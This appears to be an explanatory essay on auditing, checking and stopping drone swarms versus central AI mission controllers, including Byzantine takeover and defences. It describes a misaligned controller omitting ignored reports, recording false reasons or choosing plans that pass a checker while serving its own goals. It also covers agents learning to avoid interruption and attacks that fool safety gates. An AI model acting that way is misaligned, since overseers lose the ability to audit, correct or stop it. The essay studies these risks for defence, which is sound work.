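An operator with a mission controller can see the whole group on one screen, although parts of the picture may be out of date. In an emergent swarm, no program needs such a picture, so engineers have to add one. This is fairly easy, because a receiving station within range could pick up the short broadcasts that the drones already send each other. The station could not direct the drones, so the operator could watch the swarm without giving it a controller.

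It is harder to show the operator what will happen next with an emergent swarm than with a mission controller. A screen can display the squares where a mission controller is about to send each drone, but for a swarm it can show only a simulated forecast, which may be wrong if the drones meet something new. With hundreds of drones, a person cannot follow individual paths in either design, so measures of the whole group, such as its centre, its spread and the share of the area it has covered, become more useful.

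### One log or 24

Suppose the 24 drones followed the wrong vehicle, and investigators want to know why. A conventional mission controller would keep one log of every report, plan and order, in sequence and timed by a single clock. Investigators could find the report that first identified the vehicle, and the flying times and battery levels that led the controller to choose drone 11. They could also rerun the planner with one input changed, such as drone 10's battery level, to see whether it would have chosen differently.

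An emergent swarm would leave 24 partial logs, each containing one drone's sensor readings, the messages it received and the velocities it chose. Storage is not a problem, because even if every drone received every broadcast, ten times a second for 20 minutes, the messages would fill about 300 megabytes across the whole group. But drones miss many of their neighbours' broadcasts, so two drones side by side could have acted on different information. The logs therefore have to record what each drone received as well as what it sent.

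Merging the drones' logs means putting events in order. Suppose drone 9 logs a vehicle at 14:02:10.0 and drone 10 logs the same vehicle at 14:02:09.8. If their clocks can differ by half a second, the times don't establish which drone saw it first. But if drone 10 received drone 9's report before recording its own sighting, drone 9 was first, whatever the clocks showed. Satellite positioning normally keeps the clocks synchronized, but jamming can block it just when something is going wrong.

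When a drone crashes or is captured, its log is lost with it. Its neighbours' logs would still contain whatever it had broadcast, and investigators might reconstruct most of its flight from those. A mission controller on a ground station avoids this problem. If the controller runs on a drone, losing that drone could mean losing the only complete log, unless the controller sends copies elsewhere.

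Investigators can check the swarm's 24 logs against one another. If drone 9's log contains no report of a vehicle, but six neighbours recorded receiving one, something is wrong with drone 9 or its log. A controller's log can't be checked this way, and it is written by the system under suspicion. A misaligned controller could leave out a report it had ignored, or record a false reason for an order. Investigators can reduce this risk by having each drone store the orders it receives and a separate machine record the traffic, perhaps in a shared ledger that exposes later changes. These records would show what the controller ordered but not why.

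Matching logs are weaker evidence if they share a source. In simulations by Yao and colleagues, every drone received the same false position. All the logs would agree, and the drone that crashed would have followed its rules. Investigators would need an outside record, such as radar or another drone's camera, to find the error. Logs from identical software can also share a fault.

Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, designed a system that builds an explanation of its actions as it runs. They simulated two drones and a ground vehicle guarding a stretch of coast against small intruding aircraft. Each task carries a chain of references back through the mission, the human authorization and the confirmed threat to the original sensor readings. Investigators can follow this chain from a vehicle's movement to the person who approved it.

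The chain still has a weakness, because some stages stamp a message with the time they produced it instead of the time of the evidence behind it. The system could therefore treat a threat as fresh for another ten seconds when the camera sighting behind it was already two seconds old. The researchers found this by running the system and have left the correction for later. Investigators relying on the times in such a log could think that the evidence was newer than it really was when the supervisor approved an attack.

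### Reasons that nobody can read

In an emergent swarm with rules like Reynolds's, investigators can explain any single drone's movement by putting the recorded positions into the formula and seeing whether separation, alignment or cohesion contributed most. Explaining a movement of the whole group is harder. If 24 drones update their velocities 20 times a second, a six-second turn involves 2,880 updates, and no single one accounts for it. Investigators can replay the turn in a simulator with one message removed and see if it still happens. If removing any one of several messages prevents the turn, it depended on all of them and had no single cause.

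A learned planner produces an explicit plan, but its reasons for choosing that plan are hidden. It may contain billions of numbers set during training, and no engineer wrote any of them to mean "avoid the village". Investigators can change its inputs and watch its plans change, as they can with a conventional planner, but they cannot read the program to find out which considerations it weighed. A language model can write out its reasoning, but that text may not match what determined its choice. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its strongest model had become harder to monitor.

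A decentralized swarm would still use learned programs. The software that recognizes the vehicle in camera images is usually a neural network, and every drone would carry it in either design. If the drones followed the wrong vehicle because that network mistook a van for a truck, an auditor could tell from 24 complete logs when the mistake happened, but not why. Engineers could also replace the written rules for choosing each drone's velocity with a trained network. That would be the worst case for an auditor, who could then neither read the rules nor predict the drones' combined behavior.

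### Checking the plan before the orders go out

A learned planner's routes can be safe to use even if nobody knows how it produced them, because checking routes for many drones is much easier than finding good ones. Before any order left the ground station, a short, conventional program could check that every route stays inside the rectangle and away from the village, that no two drones come within 30 m of each other, that each has enough battery to return, and that any vehicle they follow is one the operator approved. If a plan failed, the program would reject it and the drones would continue with the last approved plan or a safe default. Engineers could then focus their proofs and tests on a few hundred lines of checking software instead of the planner.

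The check has to be outside the planner's control. Borghoff and colleagues put a separate safety program on each simulated vehicle to compare commands with the vehicle's own sensor readings. In one test, they replaced a drone's control software with a version that flew towards a building and ignored the safety program's veto. When the control software was responsible for applying the veto, the drone hit the building in all ten runs. When a separate gate stood between that software and the autopilot, the drone stopped about 6 m short in all ten.

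Ten runs are too few to show that the gate never fails, because the results are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. The gate also ran on the same computer as the software it was restraining, so the experiment didn't test whether it would survive an attack on the whole computer. Borghoff and colleagues acknowledge that only a test with the gate on separate hardware can show that.

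In an earlier version of their system, two drones collided despite safety checks on each one. The tasking program kept assigning an intruder to whichever drone was nearest, and as the intruder moved, both drones ended up chasing it and collided where their paths met. The safety programs were running, but each drone's proximity sensor faced only forwards. A check of the whole plan could have caught the mistake much earlier by rejecting any plan that sent two drones to one target.

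A mission controller makes that kind of check possible because there is a whole plan to examine, whereas an emergent swarm has no such plan. Each drone can carry a gate that enforces its own limits on height, area and distance, but the gate can't enforce a limit on the group, such as no more than two drones near the village at once, without information from the other drones. Engineers could make the drones share that information and agree before moving, but the swarm would lose some of the speed that led them to choose local rules.

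The checker also needs its own information. If it gets positions from the controller, and the controller's data is false, it can approve an unsafe plan. The drones could send their reports directly to both programs, but this doesn't help if the reports are false. When Borghoff and colleagues fed their system forged sightings of an aircraft that didn't exist, it confirmed the threat in every run. Only a supervisor's refusal to give permission prevented a response.

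A checker also cannot enforce an intention that nobody wrote down. Many search plans would satisfy every limit on distance, area and battery, and some would leave the road unwatched for ten minutes. A misaligned controller could choose one of those plans whenever that served its own goals, and the checker would approve it. To detect this, auditors would have to compare the controller's choices with the alternatives it rejected, over many missions, and look for a preference that the operator never gave it.

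## Which design is easier to stop?

A separate checker can reject a bad plan before any order leaves the ground station, but the operator also needs a way to stop drones already in the air. In both designs, whether the drones stop depends mainly on what each one does when it receives no messages. A mission controller looks easier to stop than an emergent swarm because there is one program to switch off, but the drones still have their last orders after the program is off.

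### Stopping the planner, the drones or one action

An operator who suspects that a mission controller has gone wrong can shut it down to stop new orders, but this may have little immediate effect on the drones. In a light show, for example, every drone already carries its timed path, so switching off the planning computer would change nothing. An emergent swarm has no planner to shut down.

To stop the drones themselves, the operator has to get a command to all 24 or rely on a rule already programmed into them. Engineers also have to define "stop". A quadcopter can hover, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay up, so it must circle or land.

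Cancelling a single action takes more care. Suppose drone 11 is following a vehicle and the operator realizes it is the wrong vehicle. If the controller deletes only drone 11's task, it may send drone 12 in its next round of planning because the vehicle has no drone assigned to it. In a swarm that auctions the job, the next-lowest bidder would take over. The cancellation therefore has to rule out the vehicle and reach every program that could assign a drone to it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) similarly says that overseers of a group of AI agents need to be able to stop a single action as well as the whole group, which means tracking every piece of work that one agent has handed to another. A mission controller already keeps a list of tasks, so central control makes it easier to cancel one action.

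A controller built around a language model may not fully drop a task when told to. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested AI agents that carried out tasks on websites while a user added, changed or withdrew instructions. Across six models, even capable agents often kept acting on assumptions that the user's update had overturned. Controlling drones is very different from using websites, but the result is a reason to have a conventional program delete the task instead of relying on the model to drop it.

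### What the drones do when the orders stop

A drone that stops receiving messages can't detect the cause. The operator may have switched off the controller, a jammer may be blocking the link, or the drone may have flown behind a hill. Its lost-link rule applies in all three cases, so a rule that engineers chose for jamming also determines what the drone does when the operator switches off the controller. The table compares four common rules, for drones that took off from one corner of the search area and fly at 20 m/s.

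| Rule | After the operator switches off the controller | What a jammer can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The drones carry out their last orders, and drone 11 follows the vehicle until its battery runs low | Little, except that the operator can't call the drones off |
| Hold | The drones hover or circle until their batteries force them to do something else | Keeps them in one place, where they use up their batteries and are easier to shoot down |
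| Return | The drones fly home, which takes up to about six minutes | Ends the search, and may reveal the launch site to anyone watching |
| Land | The drones come down where they are | Ends the search, and may put the drones on a road or in enemy hands |

A jammer that also blocks satellite positioning makes some of these rules unreliable. A returning drone may not find its way home, and a hovering one may drift with the wind.

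Engineers can combine the rules. A drone might hold its position for 30 seconds, then return, and land early if its battery is too low for the trip. The wait is needed because short gaps in communication are normal. The Hungarian quadcopters missed 20 to 60% of nearby broadcasts in ordinary flight, so a rule triggered by the first missing message would send drones home constantly.

### How a stop order spreads

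If the operator's radio can't reach every drone, the drones can relay a stop order to each other. Suppose the 24 drones form a grid of six by four, each in contact only with the drones directly north, south, east and west of it, and the operator can reach only the drone in one corner. The order then needs eight relays to reach the opposite corner, five along and three across. At half a second per relay, that takes 4 seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 m/s covers 80 m.

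The drone then has to brake. In simulations by Borghoff and colleagues, a quadcopter flying at 5 m/s needed about 4 m to stop. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at the same deceleration a quadcopter flying at 20 m/s would need about 64 m.

The delay depends on where the order enters the group. If the operator could reach a drone near the middle of the grid, no drone would be more than five relays away, and the order would reach them all within 2.5 seconds. Lost messages add to the delay. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the drones try again every half second, eight relays along a single path take 6.7 seconds on average. A grid offers many paths, so the order would usually arrive sooner. But if six drones have flown behind a hill and none of them can reach the rest, the order never gets to them, and they cannot detect that they missed it.

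A stop order needs its own message, which every drone obeys and repeats at once, because averaging the order with other values would weaken it. Suppose four drones in a line average their speeds with their neighbours', as they did with their headings earlier. Three are flying at 20 m/s and the one at the end has stopped. If they keep averaging, all four settle at 16 m/s. The stop message also needs a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but every drone can check. Otherwise, an outsider could ground the whole group with one false message.

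### Broadcasts and permissions that run out

A direct broadcast avoids the relays. One strong transmitter can reach all 24 drones in a fraction of a second, whether or not they normally take orders from a controller. But as with a relayed order, a drone that doesn't receive the broadcast keeps flying.

The alternative is to give the drones a permission that expires unless the operator renews it. A drone that loses contact, for example behind a hill, then has to stop when its permission runs out. The drawback is that drones may also stop when the operator wants them to continue. Suppose the operator sends a renewal every two seconds, each permission lasts ten seconds, and a drone misses half the renewals at random. The chance that a drone has missed the last five is 1 in 32, so with 24 drones, the chance that at least one has no valid permission at any given moment is about 53%. A 30-second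 permission reduces the chance for each drone to about 1 in 33,000, but a drone flying at 20 m/s could then travel 600 m after its last renewal instead of 200 m.

If drones relay the renewals, each copy must include the time the operator issued the renewal. A drone that counted ten seconds from when it received a copy could keep flying on old renewals that its neighbours were still passing around.

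Borghoff and colleagues used expiring permissions in their simulated coastal defence. The supervisor's authorization lasted 15 seconds, and each mission released under it lasted ten. When the intruding aircraft left the camera's view, the drone sent after it waited at the aircraft's last known position until the mission expired, then returned without needing a stop order. However, the system could release new missions until the authorization expired, so one released at the last moment could still be running 25 seconds after the supervisor gave the authorization.

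Short evidence lifetimes also limit how long a person can take to decide. A mission followed in every run when the supervisor approved within ten seconds of the system first confirming a threat, but in none when approval took 20 seconds, because the evidence had expired after about 18.5 seconds. An operator who takes half a minute to check whether the target is a civilian aircraft would need longer lifetimes or fresh sightings.

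An expiring permission lets a jammer stop the drones. Engineers can limit this by using separate permissions for different actions. If permission to strike lasted 10 seconds and permission to search lasted 20 minutes, a jammer could prevent a strike within 10 seconds but might need up to 20 minutes to end the search.

### When it helps to wait

An operator who can reach a swarm may still do better to let it settle before giving another command. Verbruggen discusses this idea, called "neglect benevolence", which comes from *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012).

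*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, by the same team, describes an experiment in which 21 people each steered 40 simulated ground robots around a field to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the group had to stay together. Each robot received each heading command with a random error, then averaged its heading with its neighbours' every two seconds.

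Participants found an average of 19.9 targets when commands and reports arrived immediately, and 16.7 when each took ten seconds. With the same delay and a display that predicted where the robots would be, they found 18.9. Participants sent about 18 heading commands with the delay, compared with 28 without it, and the robots stayed better connected because they had more time to agree.

If each heading command leaves the robots 40 degrees apart and each round of averaging halves the difference, an operator who sends a new command after every round never gets the difference below 20 degrees. Waiting five rounds, or ten seconds, reduces it to about one degree.

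Participants found the most targets when there was no delay, which was also when they sent the most commands, so the experiment doesn't show that waiting is always better. It also provides little evidence about emergency stops. The robots had a stop command that switched off their motors without requiring them to agree first. Neglect benevolence is a reason to be patient when redirecting a swarm, but it is a poor reason to delay a stop.

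Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, later proved that the effect exists for a class of swarms with linear dynamics and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to send the next command. They thought people would need the algorithm because people are poor at estimating this time themselves.

Recent work shows that it is still hard to decide when to step in. *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on supervising robot fleets, points out that no general measure reliably predicts whether a plan will stay sound once the robots start carrying it out. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a robot stepped in when they saw clear signs of trouble, such as the robot standing still. Experienced operators gave it more time and stepped in when it became inefficient or failed. Neither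 habit would help much with a drone that is smoothly following the wrong vehicle.

*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) explores a way to influence a swarm without commanding it. A person controls one helper robot, which herds the others as a sheepdog herds sheep. The others follow Reynolds's flocking rules, plus a rule to move away from the helper. An operator could use such a helper to push drones away from a village even if the drones accepted no commands. But this would keep them moving, so it's a poor substitute for stopping them.

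### Handing control back

Many stops are temporary, and restarting has its own risks. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone that had to cross a 20 m square among ten moving aircraft. A neural network with a memory of earlier observations steered it, and another controller sometimes took over for a second or two. They ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, with and without the interruption.

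One test compared pairs of runs, with and without a single two-second interruption. In 48% of the pairs, the drone failed only in the interrupted run. Splitting the two seconds into four short interruptions reduced this to about 30%. While another controller is steering, the network's memory fills with the results of that controller's manoeuvres, which affects the network's later decisions. Wiping the memory made collisions more common, because it also removed useful information.

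Networks that took account of the interruption had collisions in 4 to 6% of pairs after regaining control, compared with 15% for the standard network. When a person interrupted the flights, their failure rate was 21 to 25%, compared with about 65% for the standard network.

These results come from a single slow drone in a very small simulated area, so the percentages wouldn't carry over to a real fleet. The problem also depends on the software. A drone that follows Reynolds's rules has little memory for an interruption to distort, while a learned mission controller has much more after building up a picture of the area over 20 minutes.

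### What drones can learn from interruptions

Drones that learn by trial and error can learn to avoid being stopped. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to choose those that bring more reward, a score its designers define. If being stopped usually lowers its score, the program may learn to avoid situations in which operators stop it. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called a single learning agent "safely interruptible" if interruptions during training do not change the behaviour it eventually learns.

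*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that a group can go wrong in ways that a single agent can't. In its example, two self-driving cars travel along a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is too close. Bob's car therefore learns from the interruptions to Adam's car to drive dangerously close, and Adam can no longer brake safely even though his brake still works.

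El Mhamdi and colleagues set two conditions for avoiding this. The agents must keep trying every action in every situation, however often people interrupt them. And what an agent learns from a particular situation and action must not depend on how likely interruptions are. A standard method called Q-learning updates an agent's estimate Q of an action's value in this way:

new Q = (1 − α)Q + α(r + γM)

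Here r is the reward, M is the highest value the agent expects from its next situation, α sets how quickly it learns, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The formula has no term for interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this kind of update meets the second condition if every agent can see what all the others did. The first condition holds if the agents reduce their random experiments slowly enough.

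The proof fails when each agent sees only its own actions. Suppose two drones each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if their choices match. The second drone currently prefers 1, and interruptions force it to choose 1. If the first drone chooses 0, its chance of a reward is

(ε/2)(1 − θ)

where ε is how often the second drone chooses at random and θ is how often people interrupt it. If ε is 0.2, the chance is 10% without interruptions and 1% when θ is 0.9. The first drone would learn that 0 is a bad choice, when in fact the operator was interrupting its partner.

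The remedy is to tell every agent at each step whether any agent was interrupted, and to leave the steps with interruptions out of the learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee. The signal is easy to supply in a simulator but not to a subgroup that has lost contact, which is a good reason to finish the learning before launch. The researchers also assume in their proofs a finite number of situations, fully visible to the agents, and a stored value for each action. They left neural networks, which most modern systems use, as an open problem.

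They also call installing a kill switch "no technical challenge". That is reasonable for one program on one computer, but much less so for 24 drones when a hill may block the signal to some of them. Their theory covers what agents learn from being stopped, and it assumes that the stop command reaches them.

A later paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), examines when agents would choose to accept supervision. It considers two robots that can each pick one of two jobs or let a human pick. In one example, the robots know they should do different jobs but not which robot should do which. The right division earns 4 and the wrong one earns 1. If both robots take the first job, they earn 3 for certain.

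If both robots let the human choose, and the human is right with probability p, they earn 4p + (1 − p) on average, which is more than 3 only if p is above two-thirds. When the robots consider both divisions equally likely, deferring is also each robot's best choice above that threshold, whatever the other does. In a more complicated game, where each robot's best choice could depend on the other's, a robot sometimes became more willing to defer as the human became less reliable. Whether drones obey a stop order should not depend on calculations like these, because drones that obeyed only a sufficiently reliable operator could ignore a correct order from one who had made mistakes earlier.

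### Resilience against obedience

Many features that help a swarm survive an attack also make it harder to stop. Zhou and Hunt want a subgroup that has lost contact to continue its task, but that subgroup can't receive a legitimate stop order. They want drones that are at risk of detection to cut their radio links, which means those drones may miss the order too. They would also let drones reject a central planner that seems compromised, so the drones may reject a legitimate stop order as fake.

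Engineers can remove part of this conflict. A hidden drone could listen for a broadcast stop order without transmitting. It couldn't acknowledge the order, so the operator would have to watch for the order's effect. Signatures would let drones distinguish a real stop order from an outsider's forgery, as long as nobody had stolen the key. Drones could also accept a stop order from any of several people, including some with no authority to order an attack, so that a hijacked planner would not control the only way to stop them.

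Lost contact is harder to deal with, because a signature can't verify a message that never arrives. A jammer can stop drones that are designed to stop when they lose contact, but if they are designed to continue, the operator can't stop them during jamming. Engineers have to decide whether an unwanted stop or an unwanted continuation would be worse. Abandoning the search may be worse for unarmed drones searching open country, but for armed drones an unwanted strike is more likely to be worse.

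### A separate cut-off on each drone

A stop order is useless if the drone's software ignores it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers put shutdown mechanisms outside an AI agent's reasoning loop, with responses ranging from slowing the agent down to shutting it down completely. On a drone, such a mechanism could be a separate circuit between the flight computer and the motors.

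Borghoff and colleagues want to build such a circuit from analog electronics, which have no software for an intruder to rewrite. Separate channels would monitor thrust, tilt, nearby obstacles, power and temperature, and any of them could block a command. The design also includes a physical emergency stop and a radio guard tone. So far they have tested only a software version in simulation. In those tests, the veto stopped a drone with hijacked control software only if a separate gate enforced it.

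They also sent a forged mission over the system's unprotected message network. The tasking program accepted it and sent a drone towards a building, but the safety program stopped the drone about 6 m away in every run. This time the separate gate made no difference, because the drone's own control software was sound and obeyed the veto.

An attack on the safety program's clock was more successful. The program ignores sensor readings that are too old, so it depends on its clock. When the researchers held the clock at zero, the program blocked every command and kept a healthy drone on the ground in all ten runs. When they froze the clock at a plausible time, the program failed to detect that its sensors had stopped sending new readings, though it could still react to a new reading that showed an obstacle. Borghoff and colleagues recommend a tamper-resistant timer on the safety board. An expiring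 permission would also need such a timer, because it would never expire on a frozen clock.

The experiments tested whether the safety program could prevent dangerous movements. They didn't test whether a person could call off a mission, because the simulation left out both the emergency stop and the guard tone. A circuit that checks for obstacles would not stop a drone that is following the wrong vehicle at a safe distance. To enforce the operator's decision, the circuit would need its own receiver and a permission it could check, and engineers would again have to decide what it should do when a jammer blocks the signal.

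They would also have to decide what the circuit cuts. In the simulation, a blocked drone held its position, which requires a working autopilot. In an earlier version, two drones collided, and holding position couldn't right a drone that had turned over. Borghoff and colleagues concluded that the veto should act directly on the motors. This would stop a drone even if its autopilot had failed or an attacker controlled it, but a quadcopter stopped this way above a village would fall on it.

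If a drone carries a separate weapon, engineers could put the cut-off on the weapon's release instead. The circuit would block any strike that lacked fresh permission, while the drone followed its ordinary lost-link rule and flew home. A jammer could then prevent the strike without making the drone crash. This doesn't work for a drone that attacks by flying into its target. Even with its explosive disabled, it would hit whatever was in front of it unless something also stopped or diverted it.

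## Can a few compromised drones take over a decentralized swarm?

A cut-off limits what one drone can do, but an attacker who controls a few drones may still influence the rest. Scharre claimed in 2015 that a swarm with no central controller "cannot be crippled or hijacked in toto".

An attacker can take over a swarm without capturing a central controller if false messages from a few drones can change what all the others do. Engineers call a robot *Byzantine* if it doesn't behave as intended, whether through fault or malice. The term covers both because the other robots usually can't tell an error caused by a broken compass from a deliberate lie.

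### A drone that never turns

The four drones in the earlier example fly in a line with headings of 0, 0, 40 and 80 degrees. If all four keep averaging their headings with their neighbours', they settle on 28 degrees. Suppose an attacker controls drone 4 and keeps its heading at 80 degrees.

| Step | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Drone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 1 | 0 | 13.3 | 40 | 80 |
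| 2 | 6.7 | 17.8 | 44.4 | 80 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 23.0 | 47.4 | 80 |
| 20 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 72.2 | 80 |
| 54 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 80 |

At ten steps per second, the three honest drones come within one degree of the attacker's heading in just over five seconds. They can't settle on any other heading. Once the headings stop changing, each honest drone's heading must equal the average of its own and its neighbours' headings. For the honest drone with the lowest heading, this is possible only if its neighbours have the same heading. The same then applies to their neighbours, and so on along the line to drone 4.

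A larger swarm only delays the result. Suppose all the drones are in contact with one another, the honest ones start at 0 degrees, and one compromised drone stays at 80. The honest drones come within one degree of 80 after 103 steps in a swarm of 24, and after 4,380 steps, or a little over seven minutes, in a swarm of 1,000.

Two drones can split a group if they hold different headings and ignore their neighbors. If drone 1 holds a heading of 0 degrees and drone 4 holds 80, drones 2 and 3 settle at about 27 and 53 degrees, and the four fly apart.

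Auctions are even easier to exploit. A compromised drone that claims to be zero metres from the vehicle wins the job of following it as soon as its bid has spread, and can then let the vehicle escape.

These attacks affect only the decisions that drones base on each other's messages. A stubborn drone can change the flock's direction, but it can't alter the other drones' stored target description or authorize them to strike.

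### How a minority can lead a flock

An attacker can also steer a flock using drones that still partly follow their neighbours. In 2005, the biologist Iain Couzin and colleagues published a computer model of moving animal groups. Each simulated animal kept a minimum distance from the others and otherwise moved towards its neighbours and aligned with them. A few "informed" animals also had a preferred direction, which they balanced against staying with the group. These few could guide the whole group, even though the others could not tell which animals were informed. Larger groups needed a smaller proportion of informed animals to be guided with the same accuracy.

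A rough calculation suggests why larger groups need a smaller proportion of informed animals. The uninformed animals have no preferred direction, and their random errors mostly cancel out, so the combined error grows only with the square root of the group's size. The informed animals' influence adds up because they all favour the same direction. If ten informed animals were enough for a group of 100, this reasoning suggests that 20 would be enough for 400 and 100 for 10,000, so the proportion would fall from 10% to 5% and then to 1%. These figures are illustrative and are not results from Couzin's model, in which the proportion also depends on how strongly the informed animals favour their direction.

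An operator can use the same effect to guide a swarm by steering a few drones, and an attacker can use it to send the swarm off course. When the informed animals in the model had strongly conflicting preferences, the group tended to follow the larger faction. An operator who noticed the attack might therefore regain control by giving more drones the correct heading. But the takeover might be hard to notice because the flock would stay together and fly smoothly.

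### Discarding the most extreme values

The stubborn drone succeeds because the others give its heading the same weight as any other. In 2013, LeBlanc and colleagues proposed a method in which drones ignore the most extreme values they receive. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers first choose F, the maximum number of compromised drones the swarm should tolerate. At every step, each drone discards the F highest and F lowest values it has received, then averages the rest with its own.

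For example, a drone with a heading of 10 degrees receives 8, 12, 14 and 80 from its neighbours. A plain average would turn it to 24.8. If F is 1, it discards 8 and 80 and turns to 12. A compromised drone could get past the filter by sending 13, but that would do little harm. As long as no more than F of a drone's neighbours are compromised, any false value it keeps must lie between two honest ones.

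The method needs a dense network. Wardega and colleagues say that, for a swarm to tolerate F compromised drones, an attacker should have to remove at least 2F + 1 drones to cut the network in two. Every drone therefore needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours, which means at least three to tolerate one compromised drone and at least 21 to tolerate ten.

The four drones in a line don't meet this requirement even when F is 1. Drones 2 and 3 each have two neighbours and discard both values, and drone 1 discards the only value it receives, so none of them ever turns. The attacker can't pull the honest drones to 80 degrees, but they can't agree on a heading either. In the six-by-four grid from the stop-order example, the four corner drones would have the same problem because they have only two neighbours each.

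A swarm with many links can still fail to agree if the links are in the wrong places. Suppose the 24 drones form two groups of 12, and each drone is in contact with everyone in its own group and exactly one drone in the other. An attacker would have to remove 12 drones to cut this network. But if one group is flying at 0 degrees and the other at 80, every drone receives only one value from the other group and discards it as extreme, so the two groups never agree even though no drone is compromised.

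*Crowd Vetting* (Mallmann-Trenn, Cavorsi and Gil, 2020) gives a condition that prevents a few compromised drones from taking over a swarm. For any two separate groups of drones, enough of the drones in them must each have at least F + 1 neighbours outside their own group, where F is the number of outside values a drone discards. Each of those drones then still has at least one outside value to learn from.

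The filter can also discard correct information. If only one of the 24 drones has found the vehicle, its neighbours will ignore its report because it differs from the others. At least F + 1 honest drones have to see the vehicle before the rest respond. A large F therefore makes the swarm slow to respond to anything new, while a small F makes it more likely that an attacker will capture more than F drones and void the guarantee.

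Drones could instead learn which opinions to trust. In *Developing Decentralised Resilience to Malicious Influence in Collective Perception Problem*, Wise, Hussein and El-Fiqi (2022) used machine learning to let simulated agents adjust how much weight they gave to others' opinions. The learned weights did not perform significantly better than fixed ones. The fixed weights were 10% for each new opinion and 90% for the agent's running average, and Wise et al. suggest that updating this slowly may already give some protection.

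### Vetting neighbours and sharing blocklists

A compromised drone may try to outvote the others by inventing more drones. In this *Sybil attack*, one transmitter broadcasts under many identities, so ten invented drones might all report the vehicle in the wrong place. Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues propose that robots detect this from the physical radio signal, because messages from one transmitter reach a receiver from the same directions even if they carry different identities.

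A single reading of this kind is unreliable, so each robot takes several and forms a provisional opinion of every neighbour. The robots then exchange these opinions, and each robot accepts the majority view among the neighbours it provisionally trusts.

Consulting neighbours saves a lot of time in large groups. In one simulated case, every robot could reach every other, there were ten detectable false or faking identities for each honest robot, and a reading was right about five times in six. With 1,000 honest robots, those that relied on their own readings needed 43 rounds of messages to have a 50% chance of sorting all the identities correctly, while those that also asked their neighbours needed six. With ten honest robots, consulting neighbours reduced the number of rounds from 22 to ten.

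This method detects invented drones but can't detect a real drone that an attacker has hijacked, because the drone's radio signal is genuine. A hijacked drone can give false opinions of its neighbours. Honest drones can outvote it only where every two neighbouring drones share more honest neighbours than hijacked ones.

Wardega and colleagues have robots judge each other by what they report. Suppose drone 9 reports the vehicle at a crossroads, but drone 10 is overhead and sees no vehicle there. Drone 10 broadcasts an accusation, and the other drones pass it on. Because a compromised drone could accuse an honest one, the others can conclude only that at least one of the two is compromised.

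Each drone pairs accusers with the drones they accuse, making as many pairs as it can without using any drone twice, and ignores reports from both members of every pair. Drones that have received the same accusations produce the same blocklist, without a vote or a leader. A blocked honest drone can still follow the target and pass on messages.

In a simulation with 200 honest and 100 compromised robots, the honest robots had blocked all the compromised ones after about 400 time steps and were following a moving target almost without error. Discarding extreme values did much worse. When F was 100, information about the target couldn't spread. When F was 15, some robots followed the target, but the false reports misled others throughout.

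The blocklist removes robots in pairs, one honest and one compromised, so blocking all 100 attackers also meant ignoring reports from 100 of the 200 honest robots. Wardega and colleagues assume that honest robots never make a false accusation. That assumption would fail if a drone's camera missed a vehicle under a tree and the drone accused the honest one that had seen it. They also rely on a central authority to issue every robot's identity before deployment, so this part of the defence is not decentralized.

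### Making lies expensive

*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) tested a defence in which robots pay tokens to submit information to the swarm. 24 small wheeled robots drove at random around a square floor, 1.9 m on each side, covered in black and white tiles. Together they had to estimate the share of white tiles, which was 25%. Each robot recorded the colour beneath it once a second, and its own estimate was the share of its readings that were white.

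Every robot kept a copy of a shared ledger, which recorded the swarm's messages in linked blocks. Changing an old block breaks its link to the later ones, so the other robots can detect the change. The robots could exchange data only within about 10 cm of each other, and new blocks were at least 15 seconds apart.

A program stored on the ledger managed the estimates and a supply of digital tokens:

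1. A robot paid 40 tokens to submit an estimate.
2. Once the program had 24 estimates, it rejected those too far from the swarm's current estimate and averaged the rest to get a new one. It accepted everything in the first round, when there was no current estimate to compare with.
3. Robots with accepted estimates got their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens from rejected ones. If the program rejected six of the 24, each of the other 18 gained 13.3 tokens.
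4. Every robot could also claim 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These payments let everyone take part at first but became steadily rarer.

A robot that kept sending bad estimates therefore ran out of tokens and could rarely afford to send another.

Strobel and colleagues made 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the 24 robots report 0% white tiles regardless of what their sensors detected. They ran each case five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation. The median error was 0.6 percentage points with no compromised robots and stayed below 2.2 with nine. They also took a plain average of all the robots' estimates, and its error rose roughly in line with the number of compromised robots. If the true share of white tiles were 25%, nine robots reporting 0% and 15 reporting 25% would average 15.6%, an error of 9.4 points. The swarm took longer to agree when more robots were compromised, because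 the program had fewer usable estimates.

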